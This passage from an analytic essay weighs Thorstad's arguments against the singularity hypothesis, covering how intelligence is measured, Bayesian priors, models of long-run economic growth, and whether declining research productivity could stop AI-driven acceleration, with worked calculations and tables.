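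The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues describe as often unrealistic and probably biased towards subjects such as mathematics. Because the index is a single number, it does not show how models specialise. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted at programming and worse on a benchmark that used images, while Google's models tended to do the opposite.

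### A scale with a true zero

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to solve the problem with a test whose scale starts at a true zero. An AI model sees the beginning of a sequence, such as the weekdays backwards interleaved with the months, and has to continue it. The difficulty, in bits, combines how much information a hint must contain for a small language model to continue the sequence correctly and the logarithm of the number of steps that model takes. An examinee's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

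A true zero makes it meaningful to say that one model has twice as many bits of ability as another. But each extra bit doubles the effort of finding the answer by systematic search, so going from 50 to 100 bits doubles a model's ability in bits and multiplies the search effort by about a quadrillion. Someone still has to decide whether to define intelligence as the number of bits or the search effort, and that choice determines whether a given trend counts as linear or exponential.

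The number of bits also depends on the small language model used to set the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo's fitted curves put the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87 bits with one such model and about 120 with a weaker one. His test ranks AI models in much the same order as the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This suggests that the two measures capture something in common, but a rank correlation doesn't show how far apart the models are.

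### Whom the problem hurts

If a defender predicts hyperbolic growth in intelligence without naming a measure, no one can test the prediction. Thorstad partly recognises this problem and asks for clarification when the numbers become very large. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who said that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent would have to explain what that meant, and why intelligence in that sense should bring equal gains in the ability to design AI. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to a predicted thousandfold gain.

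But Thorstad faces the same demand when he says that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. Some of his evidence is Elo ratings for chess and Go, and those gains would be exponential if he had measured playing strength instead. He invites his opponents to supply measures that grow exponentially and says that nobody has offered a plausible one. Playing strength is a candidate for games, and METR's time horizon, published after his paper, is a candidate for work on computers. Like Elo ratings, neither measures general intelligence.

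Thorstad could answer that his opponents should be the first to name a measure, because they are making the ambitious claim. That would justify not believing their claim, but it would not support his further claim that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, which also needs a scale for measuring intelligence.

Both sides could avoid much of the difficulty by comparing dates instead of amounts. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings the progress that people alone would have made in a decade. To check this, we would judge whether a system built after one year of faster research is at least as capable as the one people alone would have built after ten. The answer is the same on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order, but we would have to know what people would have achieved without AI. Davidson and Houlden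 come close to this approach by forecasting in years of progress, but they still need a measure for extrapolating the recent pace.

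## Whether accelerating growth is a more extraordinary claim than steady growth

The first of Thorstad's five reasons is the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. An extraordinary claim here is one with a low prior, meaning a low probability before the evidence comes in. Thorstad thinks defenders of the singularity hypothesis must give "many excellent reasons", and that it isn't enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible, that nothing we know rules it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

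The maxim determines how much evidence the defenders need, unlike his other four reasons, which identify obstacles to growth. Its force therefore depends on how low the prior is and why it is low.

### The burden of proof as odds

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes the demand precise. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

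new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the singularity hypothesis starts at a probability of 1 percent. Raising it to 10 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to 1, and raising it to 50 percent takes 99 to 1. Defenders could come close to 50 percent without any spectacular discovery, because four independent pieces of evidence, each with a modest ratio of 3 to 1, multiply to 81 to 1 and bring the probability to about 45 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

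| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Probability after four pieces at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,111 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 111 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 11 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 45% |
| 10% | none | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Thorstad doesn't put a number on his prior. As the last column shows, two people with different priors could agree about all the evidence and still end up at 0.8 percent and 90 percent.

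The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If four growth models all assume that AI systems can replace human researchers, they will probably be right or wrong together. In the worst case they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Evidence is also weak if the rival hypothesis explains it almost as well. Fast progress in AI up to now is nearly as probable if growth later flattens as if it explodes, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's mind about which will happen.

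Thorstad must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If his prior is low because growth usually runs into scarce ideas and physical limits, then when he cites those facts again as separate reasons for doubt, they should lower the probability further only if they give us information specific to AI.

### Comparison classes

A prior usually comes from a comparison class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes we know. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) looks for the comparison classes behind the feeling that forecasts about AI are "too wild". Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, suggests that people who react this way often have a simple, relevant way of looking at the matter that makes the forecast improbable. For example, when founders predict that their company will be the next Google, we think of all the other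 founders who hoped for the same thing.

Karnofsky had been most troubled by the comparison with other centuries. He gives a probability of 15 to 30 percent that this century is the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if their future is as long as their past, a randomly chosen century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. He argues for the higher probability because civilisation and computing are both so recent. But to get from 1 in 1,000 to his own estimate, he needs evidence that is about 180 to 430 times more likely if this century is the most important than if it is not. He accepts that this leaves him with a burden of proof.

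He gets a much higher prior by considering only how long people have tried to build AI with general human abilities, how much effort they have spent, and their lack of success so far. A report he cites uses this method to estimate an 8 percent chance of such AI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. The effort began only in the 1950s, so a few decades of failure don't show that the task will take thousands of years. This is a good answer to people who consider human-level AI far-fetched, but Thorstad's low prior is for the growth that would follow it.

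Technologies are a better comparison for that growth, and they include some long exponential trends. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, or 25 doublings. Readers discussing Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) disagreed about how common such trends are. One cited studies in which the prices of certain chemicals and other products followed exponential trends for more than 30 years. Another looked at similar graphs and thought many of the curves were levelling off.

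Biological growth can be even faster, but it always ends. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes in a laboratory multiply a thousandfold in 3 hours and 20 minutes. After two days at that rate, they would outweigh the Earth. A thousandfold increase is therefore ordinary in biology, but endless growth is impossible. A biologist could call the singularity hypothesis unremarkable or absurd, depending on which part they considered first.

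These cases show that exponential growth through several orders of magnitude isn't improbable in itself. Thorstad's claim that the hypothesis is extraordinary must therefore rest on its details: that the growing quantity is general intelligence, that it grows very fast or at an accelerating proportional rate, and that it carries machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. We have no record of anything that meets this description. That is a reason for a low prior, but with no similar cases to count, it is also a reason to distrust any particular number.

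The prior also depends on the strength of the claim, because a claim can't be more probable than a weaker claim it implies. Suppose we agree on a scale for intelligence and give machines a 20 percent chance of quickly becoming ten times as intelligent as people. If they have the same chance of making each further tenfold gain, the prior is 4 percent for a hundredfold lead and 0.8 percent for a thousandfold lead. To reach even odds, the tenfold claim needs evidence that favors it by 4 to 1, and the thousandfold claim needs evidence that favors it by 124 to 1.

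In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad calls the weak version of the hypothesis "an entirely different claim" and accuses its advocates of backing away from what earlier writers said. He is right that evidence for modest acceleration doesn't establish the stronger hypothesis. But if the claims are so different, the low prior of the strong one doesn't carry over to the weak one, and he would need a separate argument that the weak one requires extraordinary evidence.

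### Why steady growth can't last

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, so a forecast of much faster growth seems to break with normal experience. Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that steady growth also becomes an extraordinary claim when projected far enough into the future.

Karnofsky starts with growth of 2 percent a year, which he considers a fair estimate for the richest economies. After 8,200 years at that rate, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's whole world economy. He concludes that the present kind of growth must end, either by speeding up until it reaches some limit, by slowing to a stop, or by giving way to a collapse.

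Some readers objected that economic value needn't use up material, since people could keep finding better ways to arrange the same atoms. Karnofsky answers in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately extreme example. Suppose a second of someone's life could be worth as much as the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent would reach even that level of value in about 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year; correcting this shortens the time to about 9,000 years.) He doesn't claim to have proved that such growth is impossible, and in the online discussion of *This Can't Go On* he describes his limit as an intuitive judgment. He asks what positive reason we have to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years.

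This is a strong argument against treating 2 percent growth as permanent, but it has little to do with the near future. If we knew only that steady growth would end sometime in the next 82 centuries, and each century were equally likely, the chance of its ending in this one would be about 1.2 percent, and part of that would be the chance of stagnation or collapse rather than acceleration. Growth of 2 percent for another 75 years would make the economy only 4.4 times as large, which is an ordinary prediction. Someone can consistently expect steady growth until 2100 and deny that it will continue until the year 10,000.

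The argument also doesn't count against Thorstad's own alternative to an explosion. He expects fast growth to flatten out, so he could accept Karnofsky's whole calculation and still think stagnation is the most likely of the three endings.

Economists disagree about whether productivity has grown exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by similar absolute amounts instead of similar percentages. If the whole economy started at 1 and gained 0.02 a year, it would be only 165 times as large after 8,200 years, and Karnofsky's problem of fitting whole economies into single atoms would not arise. Total output also depends on the amounts of labour and capital, so this result doesn't refute him. But it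 is an example of growth whose percentage rate falls over time, and it has a better claim to be normal than his 2 percent for ever.

In the study, evidence also overcame a low prior. The three economists initially thought the additive model was improbable because growth theory assumes exponential productivity growth, but their data favoured it.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The fact that steady growth must end does not show that an acceleration is likely, so Karnofsky also appeals to history. Growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the human population. He explained this with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

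Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tests this pattern on estimates of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. His basic equation is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is gross world product, *s* is a constant and *B* expresses how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. This is Ord's equation for AI capability with *p* = 1 + *B*, so any *B* above 0 gives a finite-time singularity. The table shows what happens to the growth rate after the economy has become a thousand times as large.

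| *B* | Growth rate after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | half the starting rate |
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.1 | twice the starting rate |
| 0.55 | 45 times the starting rate |
| 1 | 1,000 times the starting rate |

Steady growth requires *B* to be exactly 0. Roodman argues that nothing in the standard models makes *B* 0 unless the modeller assumes it, for example by having technology improve at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If past output can increase every input to production, growth almost always speeds up or slows down. He therefore finds acceleration easier to explain than the near-constant growth of American income per person, which has averaged 1.7 percent a year since 1820. One proposed explanation is steady population growth, but the growth rate of the American population fell from 2.9 percent in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

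Roodman also adds random shocks to the equation, so that an epidemic or an early invention can affect all later growth. Using estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, he finds a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the economy of 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10^−69.

The 10^−69 probability accounts for the shocks inside the model but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Even a 1 percent chance of that would matter far more. Roodman recognises that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He treats it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and he considers both an implosion and much faster growth possible.

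The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history without continuous acceleration. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits two million years of world product with three periods of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. World product grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth in each period was about a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode could begin within a century, with a doubling time of days or weeks.

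The prior from Hanson's periods depends on how we measure the time between transitions. If we count by the calendar, two great accelerations in roughly a hundred centuries imply about a 2 percent chance of another per century. If we count by growth, the interval between transitions is a few hundredfold, or about eight doublings. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace eight doublings take about 150 years, so a new mode could be due soon. Two transitions are far too few to establish which method is right. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that we have no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but he still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

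### The quality of the historical data

The Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth in the early 21st century. That prediction depends on knowing how fast the ancient economy was growing, and Garfinkel argues that we don't. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also examined archaeological data that economists had not used, and found little support for growth rates that rose in proportion to the size of the economy. He is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing hyperbolic trend.

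Estimates of past growth rates are sensitive to errors in the population data. Suppose historians believe that world population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500, doubling about every 1,100 years. If the true population in year 1 was 50% larger than they think, it grew only 1.67-fold and doubled about every 2,000 years. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, agrees that errors of this size are plausible. He adds that radiocarbon evidence is compatible with a doubling time of around 2,000 years in the earlier period too, so the apparent acceleration between the two periods could be due to bad data.

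But Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration. Discarding unreliable figures weakens the evidence for the pattern but isn't evidence against it, so he thinks we should mostly return to our priors. A model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve, and would fit better for that reason alone. He also thinks the three-exponential model is a poor fit for the more reliable figures since 1500. Another participant had a different prior about the shape of past growth, finding it easier to think of specific causes, such as farming, for sudden jumps than for smooth acceleration.

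In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* is 1, when a singularity requires only that *B* be greater than 0. He also asks for explicit statistical models, because almost any curve seems to fit history if nobody specifies which errors would count against it. But he concedes that his own model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10 percent chance of output reaching its 1820 level, which suggests that growth speeds up in episodes. He also says he would put significant weight on those episodes being entirely behind us.

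If the economy's accelerations are over, that helps Thorstad's case, because past accelerations would then give no support to a forecast of another. Growth rates have changed by large factors over the long record, so "the economy has never done this" is a poor argument against much faster growth. But the record doesn't give us a reliable date or probability for the next change.

### Would AI restart the feedback loop?

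Once families began to have fewer children, higher output no longer produced more people with ideas, which broke the feedback loop behind Kremer's model. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain both the long acceleration and the roughly constant growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that when ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population produces steady growth. But if output could again be turned into more researchers, growth could become super-exponential.

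AI systems might make that possible, because companies can build computers much faster than families raise children. The historical argument then depends on whether AI can replace a missing part of a mechanism that may once have driven growth, rather than on extending an old curve.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments on both sides. They define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous maximum by at least 30 percent, so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. One of their arguments uses a simple model in which

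*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including AI systems that can do all the work of people. The exponent *β* says how much output rises when the number of machines rises and technology stays the same. If *β* is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much.

Technology also improves when the economy invests more in research, though with diminishing returns. Using an estimate for the whole American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that doubling research investment eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If *β* is 1, doubling both machines and research investment multiplies output by 2.5. The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest, so its next doubling takes less time. If *β* is 0.6, output rises by a factor of only 1.9 and growth slows. Growth accelerates in this model when *β*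 is above 0.68, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

A second calculation requires no improvement in technology and treats AI workers as something an economy can buy with its savings. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match the computing done by a human brain costs about 15,000 dollars. If software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year. By their formula, to grow that fast it would have to save almost half of its output if each AI worker cost 50,000 dollars, and all of it at 150,000 dollars. The result therefore depends heavily on the cost of AI workers, which don't exist yet. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that if automation happened within a few years, it could produce a temporary burst of explosive growth.

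They then consider nine objections, including regulation, slow-growing inputs such as land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services provided by other people. They find that many are not quantified. For example, a critic may be right that some scarce input would limit growth but not have shown that the limit is below 30 percent a year. But they consider several objections credible and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

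Christiano's comments suggest why growth might not be rising yet even if AI were about to transform the economy. He imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up 10 percent of the total, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and perhaps ten points a year or two later. While it was still one-thousandth of the economy, it would add at most a tenth of a point. Ordinary growth figures are therefore only weak evidence against an approaching acceleration, though they are no evidence for one.

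If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, rapid economic growth is not too strange to consider. But explosive economic growth differs from an intelligence explosion. At 30 percent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years and takes 26 years to grow a thousandfold, which is slower than most singularity scenarios. An economy could also reach that rate by building billions of AI workers no more intelligent than people. Their review therefore raises the prior for the kind of economic claim that Thorstad set aside as contentious but worth considering, but raises it much less for the singularity hypothesis, which he attacks.

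We also shouldn't treat Erdil and Besiroglu's review and the work of Roodman, Davidson and Karnofsky as independent evidence, because they rely on similar growth theory and much of the same history. Roodman and Davidson wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy while Karnofsky helped to run it, and it also supported the review. This overlap doesn't make any of them wrong, but one mistake in the shared theory would affect them all.

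### When the inputs to AI progress stop rising

Karnofsky's reasoning about steady growth applies to AI on a much shorter timescale. Recent progress has depended on rapidly increasing amounts of computing power and research effort. Thorstad points out that hardware companies kept up the pace of improvement by devoting far more labour and capital to it, and he cites work arguing that AI developers can't keep increasing their use of computing power as they have. If spending on AI started at half a percent of world output and doubled every year, it would exceed total world output in the eighth year. Limits on chips and electricity could stop this growth sooner.

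Slower growth in the inputs to AI would by itself slow progress. If AI capability rises by one step whenever the inputs double, it rises by one step a year while they double every year. If input growth then falls to 4 percent a year, the next step takes almost 18 years. Someone who expects the recent pace of AI progress to continue is therefore making a stronger claim than it seems, because they have to explain what will replace the growth in inputs.

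Defenders of the singularity hypothesis answer that AI systems will do the research themselves. A company with a fixed number of chips and employees could still increase its research effort if each new generation of AI did more research on the same hardware. Progress would then no longer depend on rising spending, and it could speed up instead of slowing down. But the AI systems would have to become good enough at research before the growth in other inputs ran out, and their extra research would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

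## Declining research productivity

Thorstad's second reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that improvements become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. At first, a catch takes minutes because some fish live in the shallows and bite at anything. Once those are gone, the remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, and a catch eventually takes days or weeks. He reports that many social scientists think nearly all research follows this pattern beyond a certain point.

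### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the difficulty by comparing how fast a technology improves with how many people work on improving it. They write the growth rate as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is thus the percentage growth that each researcher produces. To count effective researchers, the economists divided spending on research by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher salaries would not look like greater effort. (Thorstad defines research productivity as the research needed for a fixed result. That is the inverse of this ratio, and it rises as ideas run out, but his argument is the same.)

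Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers. The productivity of chip research therefore fell 18-fold, or about 6.5 percent a year. Bloom and his colleagues report the same pattern everywhere they looked, across a range of industries, products and firms. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) later applied the method to firms in China and Germany and also found declines.

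Thorstad adds two cases from other fields. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the United States approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Alston and colleagues (2000) found that rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth. Scarce ideas may not explain all of this decline. Regulators also demanded much more testing of new drugs after the 1950s, which would have raised the cost of each approval even if good drugs had been no harder to find.

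The size of the decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the study, questions this benchmark. A team that adds the same absolute amount every year achieves a smaller percentage gain each time, so its measured research productivity falls. If Jones, López-Salido and Philippon are right that the productivity of whole economies rises by similar absolute amounts over time, we should expect percentage growth per researcher to fall even when researchers contribute as much as before.

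Chip researchers became less productive over the period if productivity is measured in doublings of computing power per dollar, but more productive if it is measured in absolute gains. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts the total gain at about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. The last doubling took 18 times as many researchers as the first but was about a million times as large, so each researcher was adding some 55,000 times as much computing power at the end as at the beginning.

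### Would AI researchers do better?

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also face declining productivity, because any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries early, and the ones that remain are harder for people and machines alike. He allows that figures for human researchers may overstate the decline that AI researchers would face. One cause of the human decline is the amount of knowledge a researcher has to master, and machines are good at handling large amounts of knowledge.

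This argument is convincing as far as it goes, since it would be odd if AI systems left the easiest ideas for improving AI until last. Thorstad limits his claim in a footnote, allowing that AI systems doing research may be more intelligent than human researchers, remember more and learn faster. His claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research AI systems could supply.

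He adds that even a slow decline would compound into a severe one over many rounds of self-improvement. If each doubling of AI capability took 10 percent more research than the one before, a doubling would take 2.6 times as much research after ten doublings and 17 times as much after thirty. He therefore thinks the decline is a greater obstacle to gains of many orders of magnitude than to modest ones.

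### Bostrom's use of Moore's law

Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from the history of computing. His illustrative model, which reaches a singularity at month 18, assumes that constant human effort would double a system's intelligence every 18 months, so recalcitrance halves with each doubling. Bostrom calls this pace roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software, in a passage that Thorstad quotes.

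Thorstad replies that chipmakers did not hold their effort constant but increased it 18-fold. He argues separately that doubling computing power is not the same as doubling intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising strongly and that Bostrom's model, corrected for this, would not give even exponential growth.

He is right about the effort, but on its own this correction does Bostrom little harm. It is each *doubling* that became 18 times harder, whereas recalcitrance is the effort per *unit* of gain. Measured in units of computing power, it fell about 55,000-fold, compared with the million-fold fall that Bostrom's assumption implies. It dropped to about 58 percent of its previous level with each doubling, where Bostrom has it dropping to 50 percent. His equation then becomes

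d*I*/d*t* = *k* *I*^0.79 (1 + *I*)

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. This equation still has a singularity. If the people working alone would still take 18 months over the first doubling, the singularity moves from month 18 to about month 22.

Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on his other correction. If intelligence rose by one equal step each time computing power doubled, each step would have taken more effort than the last, and recalcitrance would have risen 18-fold. But whether progress comes in equal steps or equal multiples depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as it did with chess ratings. The record of chip research shows that Bostrom misdescribed the past, but not that improving a machine gets harder in the sense Bostrom's model requires.

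### When progress supplies the researchers

The main reply to Thorstad accepts that research productivity falls. In his comparison of research to fishing in a pond, if the catch pays for new boats, the fleet's total catch may grow each year even as each boat catches less.

AI progress could speed up even as research productivity falls. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies of it. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Research productivity then falls by a third at every step, but because the workforce has doubled, each doubling takes only 1.5/2, or three quarters, as long as the one before. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research, it takes a quarter longer than the one before, and progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

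In the table below, the first doubling always takes a year. The last column shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would take with no added researchers.

| Research needed, relative to previous doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | All ten, constant workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 times | 7 months | 3 days | 2.4 years | 21 years |
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 27 days | 3.8 years | 113 years |
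| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | about 1,000 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 7.5 years | 33 years | about 6,400 years |

The numbers in the last column are so large because research requirements compound, as Thorstad points out, but the workforce compounds too. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the tenth takes 38 times as much as the first, and by then there are 512 times as many researchers to do it. Progress accelerates when this multiplier is below 2 and slows when it is above 2.

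Thorstad's paper is consistent with this, because in it Thorstad claims only that falling productivity puts substantial downward pressure on growth. He went further in a blog post about a future where AI systems do all the AI research, writing that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow". A reader quoted the post while discussing a forum user's summary of the Global Priorities Institute working paper, and objected that the systems' research output could grow faster than the difficulty. The reader added that Thorstad avoids this mistake in the paper. The objection is correct, and the table's first two rows are counterexamples to the claim in the blog post.

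Thorstad notes that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis, such as Roodman's and Davidson's, already build declining research productivity into their models. He presents this as a concession to him, but it helps the hypothesis's proponents more than he suggests. Growth can still accelerate in Roodman's and Davidson's models, so they also show that the decline isn't enough to prevent an explosion.

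The top row of the table uses the multiplier from chip research, where an 18-fold rise over 20 doublings works out to about 16 percent per doubling. Shulman made essentially this calculation, telling Patel that the industry got four to five doublings of computing power for each doubling of its researchers. If that computing power could have done the researchers' work, one of those doublings would have covered the added difficulty and the others would have sped up the next round. He considers an 18-fold increase in the demand for labour trivial next to a million-fold increase in its supply.

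An example answers Equitable Growth's question about the benchmark. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to AI capability. At a capability of 100, there are 100 researchers, and if each adds 0.1, capability grows by 10 percent. At 200, there are 200 researchers, and if each still adds 0.1, it again grows by 10 percent. A constant absolute gain per researcher is therefore enough for exponential growth, and a rising gain makes growth accelerate. In chip research, the absolute gain per researcher rose 55,000-fold.

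### Why chips are an imperfect guide

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay by a sceptic, points out that engineers design chips with demanding software, which runs faster on better chips, yet this loop has never led to runaway growth in computing. Shulman's account suggests why it hasn't, despite the favourable numbers for chips. People did most of the work, and computer time was never the main cost of designing or making chips. Better chips made engineers more productive, but the industry could add engineers only by hiring them.

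The essay's own explanation is that a feedback loop can exist but be too weak to sustain itself. In its example, a company spends 10 million dollars a year on manufacturing and pays 5 million for research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. The research saves 300,000 dollars a year, so it takes over 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund a growing research programme. Teachers also train other teachers, but this hasn't caused runaway growth in the quality of teaching. The essay leaves open whether AI will go the same way, and suggests comparing how fast AI improves with how fast spending on research rises. If progress lasts only as long as spending grows exponentially, the essay argues, that would be evidence against an explosion.

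Whether spending has to grow is too strict a test while people still do most of the research. Chip research would have failed it for four decades because progress depended throughout on a growing workforce, even though its multiplier was far below 2. It is more informative to measure how many doublings of progress each doubling of research produces.

There are better reasons not to project the top row onto AI. A doubled workforce may do less than twice as much useful research if many of its members have the same ideas. Research also needs things besides researchers, and Shulman accepts that any input the machines can't supply would eventually become a bottleneck. Better chip designs benefit only chips made afterwards, whereas better software can run at once on existing chips. Shulman therefore considers software more important to an intelligence explosion, and the figures for chips don't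 directly measure how quickly ideas for better software run out.

The multiplier also doesn't have to stay constant. Thorstad makes a similar point against Chalmers, who used Alan Turing as evidence that a small advantage in design ability leads to large differences in the machines designed. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is weak evidence about later stages. An AI system that had just begun to do its own research might likewise find many improvements that people had overlooked, and then find fewer.

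Suppose the second doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the first, the third takes 1.6 times as much as the second, and the multiplier rises by 0.1 with each further doubling. If the first doubling takes a year and the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up until the sixth and seventh doublings, which take about five months each, and then slows. The first thousandfold gain takes less than six years, but the next takes 52. In a case like this, Thorstad would be right that the acceleration could not last, but AI would already have improved a great deal, as his opponents argue.

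Thorstad's objection therefore refutes the argument that an explosion will follow simply because AI systems will do AI research. A defender of the singularity hypothesis has to show that the multiplier is below 2 and would stay there long enough. A sceptic who predicts that progress will slow has to show that the multiplier is above 2 or soon will be, and evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to show this. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the same two forces in AI software, using data on how fast the software has improved and how much research that took.

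## When automated research speeds itself up

The comparison of multipliers assumed that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, a co-author of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published an equation that gives a more general rule. It accounts for duplicated work as well as scarcer ideas, and it yields a single number that researchers have tried to estimate from the history of software.

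### Jones's equation

Let *A* be the level of a technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and let *L* be the number of researchers working on it. Jones's equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41 percent, because some of them pursue the same ideas or lose time coordinating. The exponent *β* expresses how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by *A*:

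growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in the technology halves the growth rate, unless the number of researchers rises to compensate.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore fades, although progress never quite stops. But if *L* grows at a constant rate, *A* settles down to a constant rate as well, at which *L*^*λ* and *A*^*β* rise equally fast:

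growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *L*

Economists call the ratio *λ*/*β* the returns to research, or *r*. If *r* is 2, the technology doubles twice for each doubling of research effort.

### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI systems take over every research task. The amount of research labour is then the stock of computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff took the same step in a model of 1985, and Hans Moravec in 1999. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

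d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

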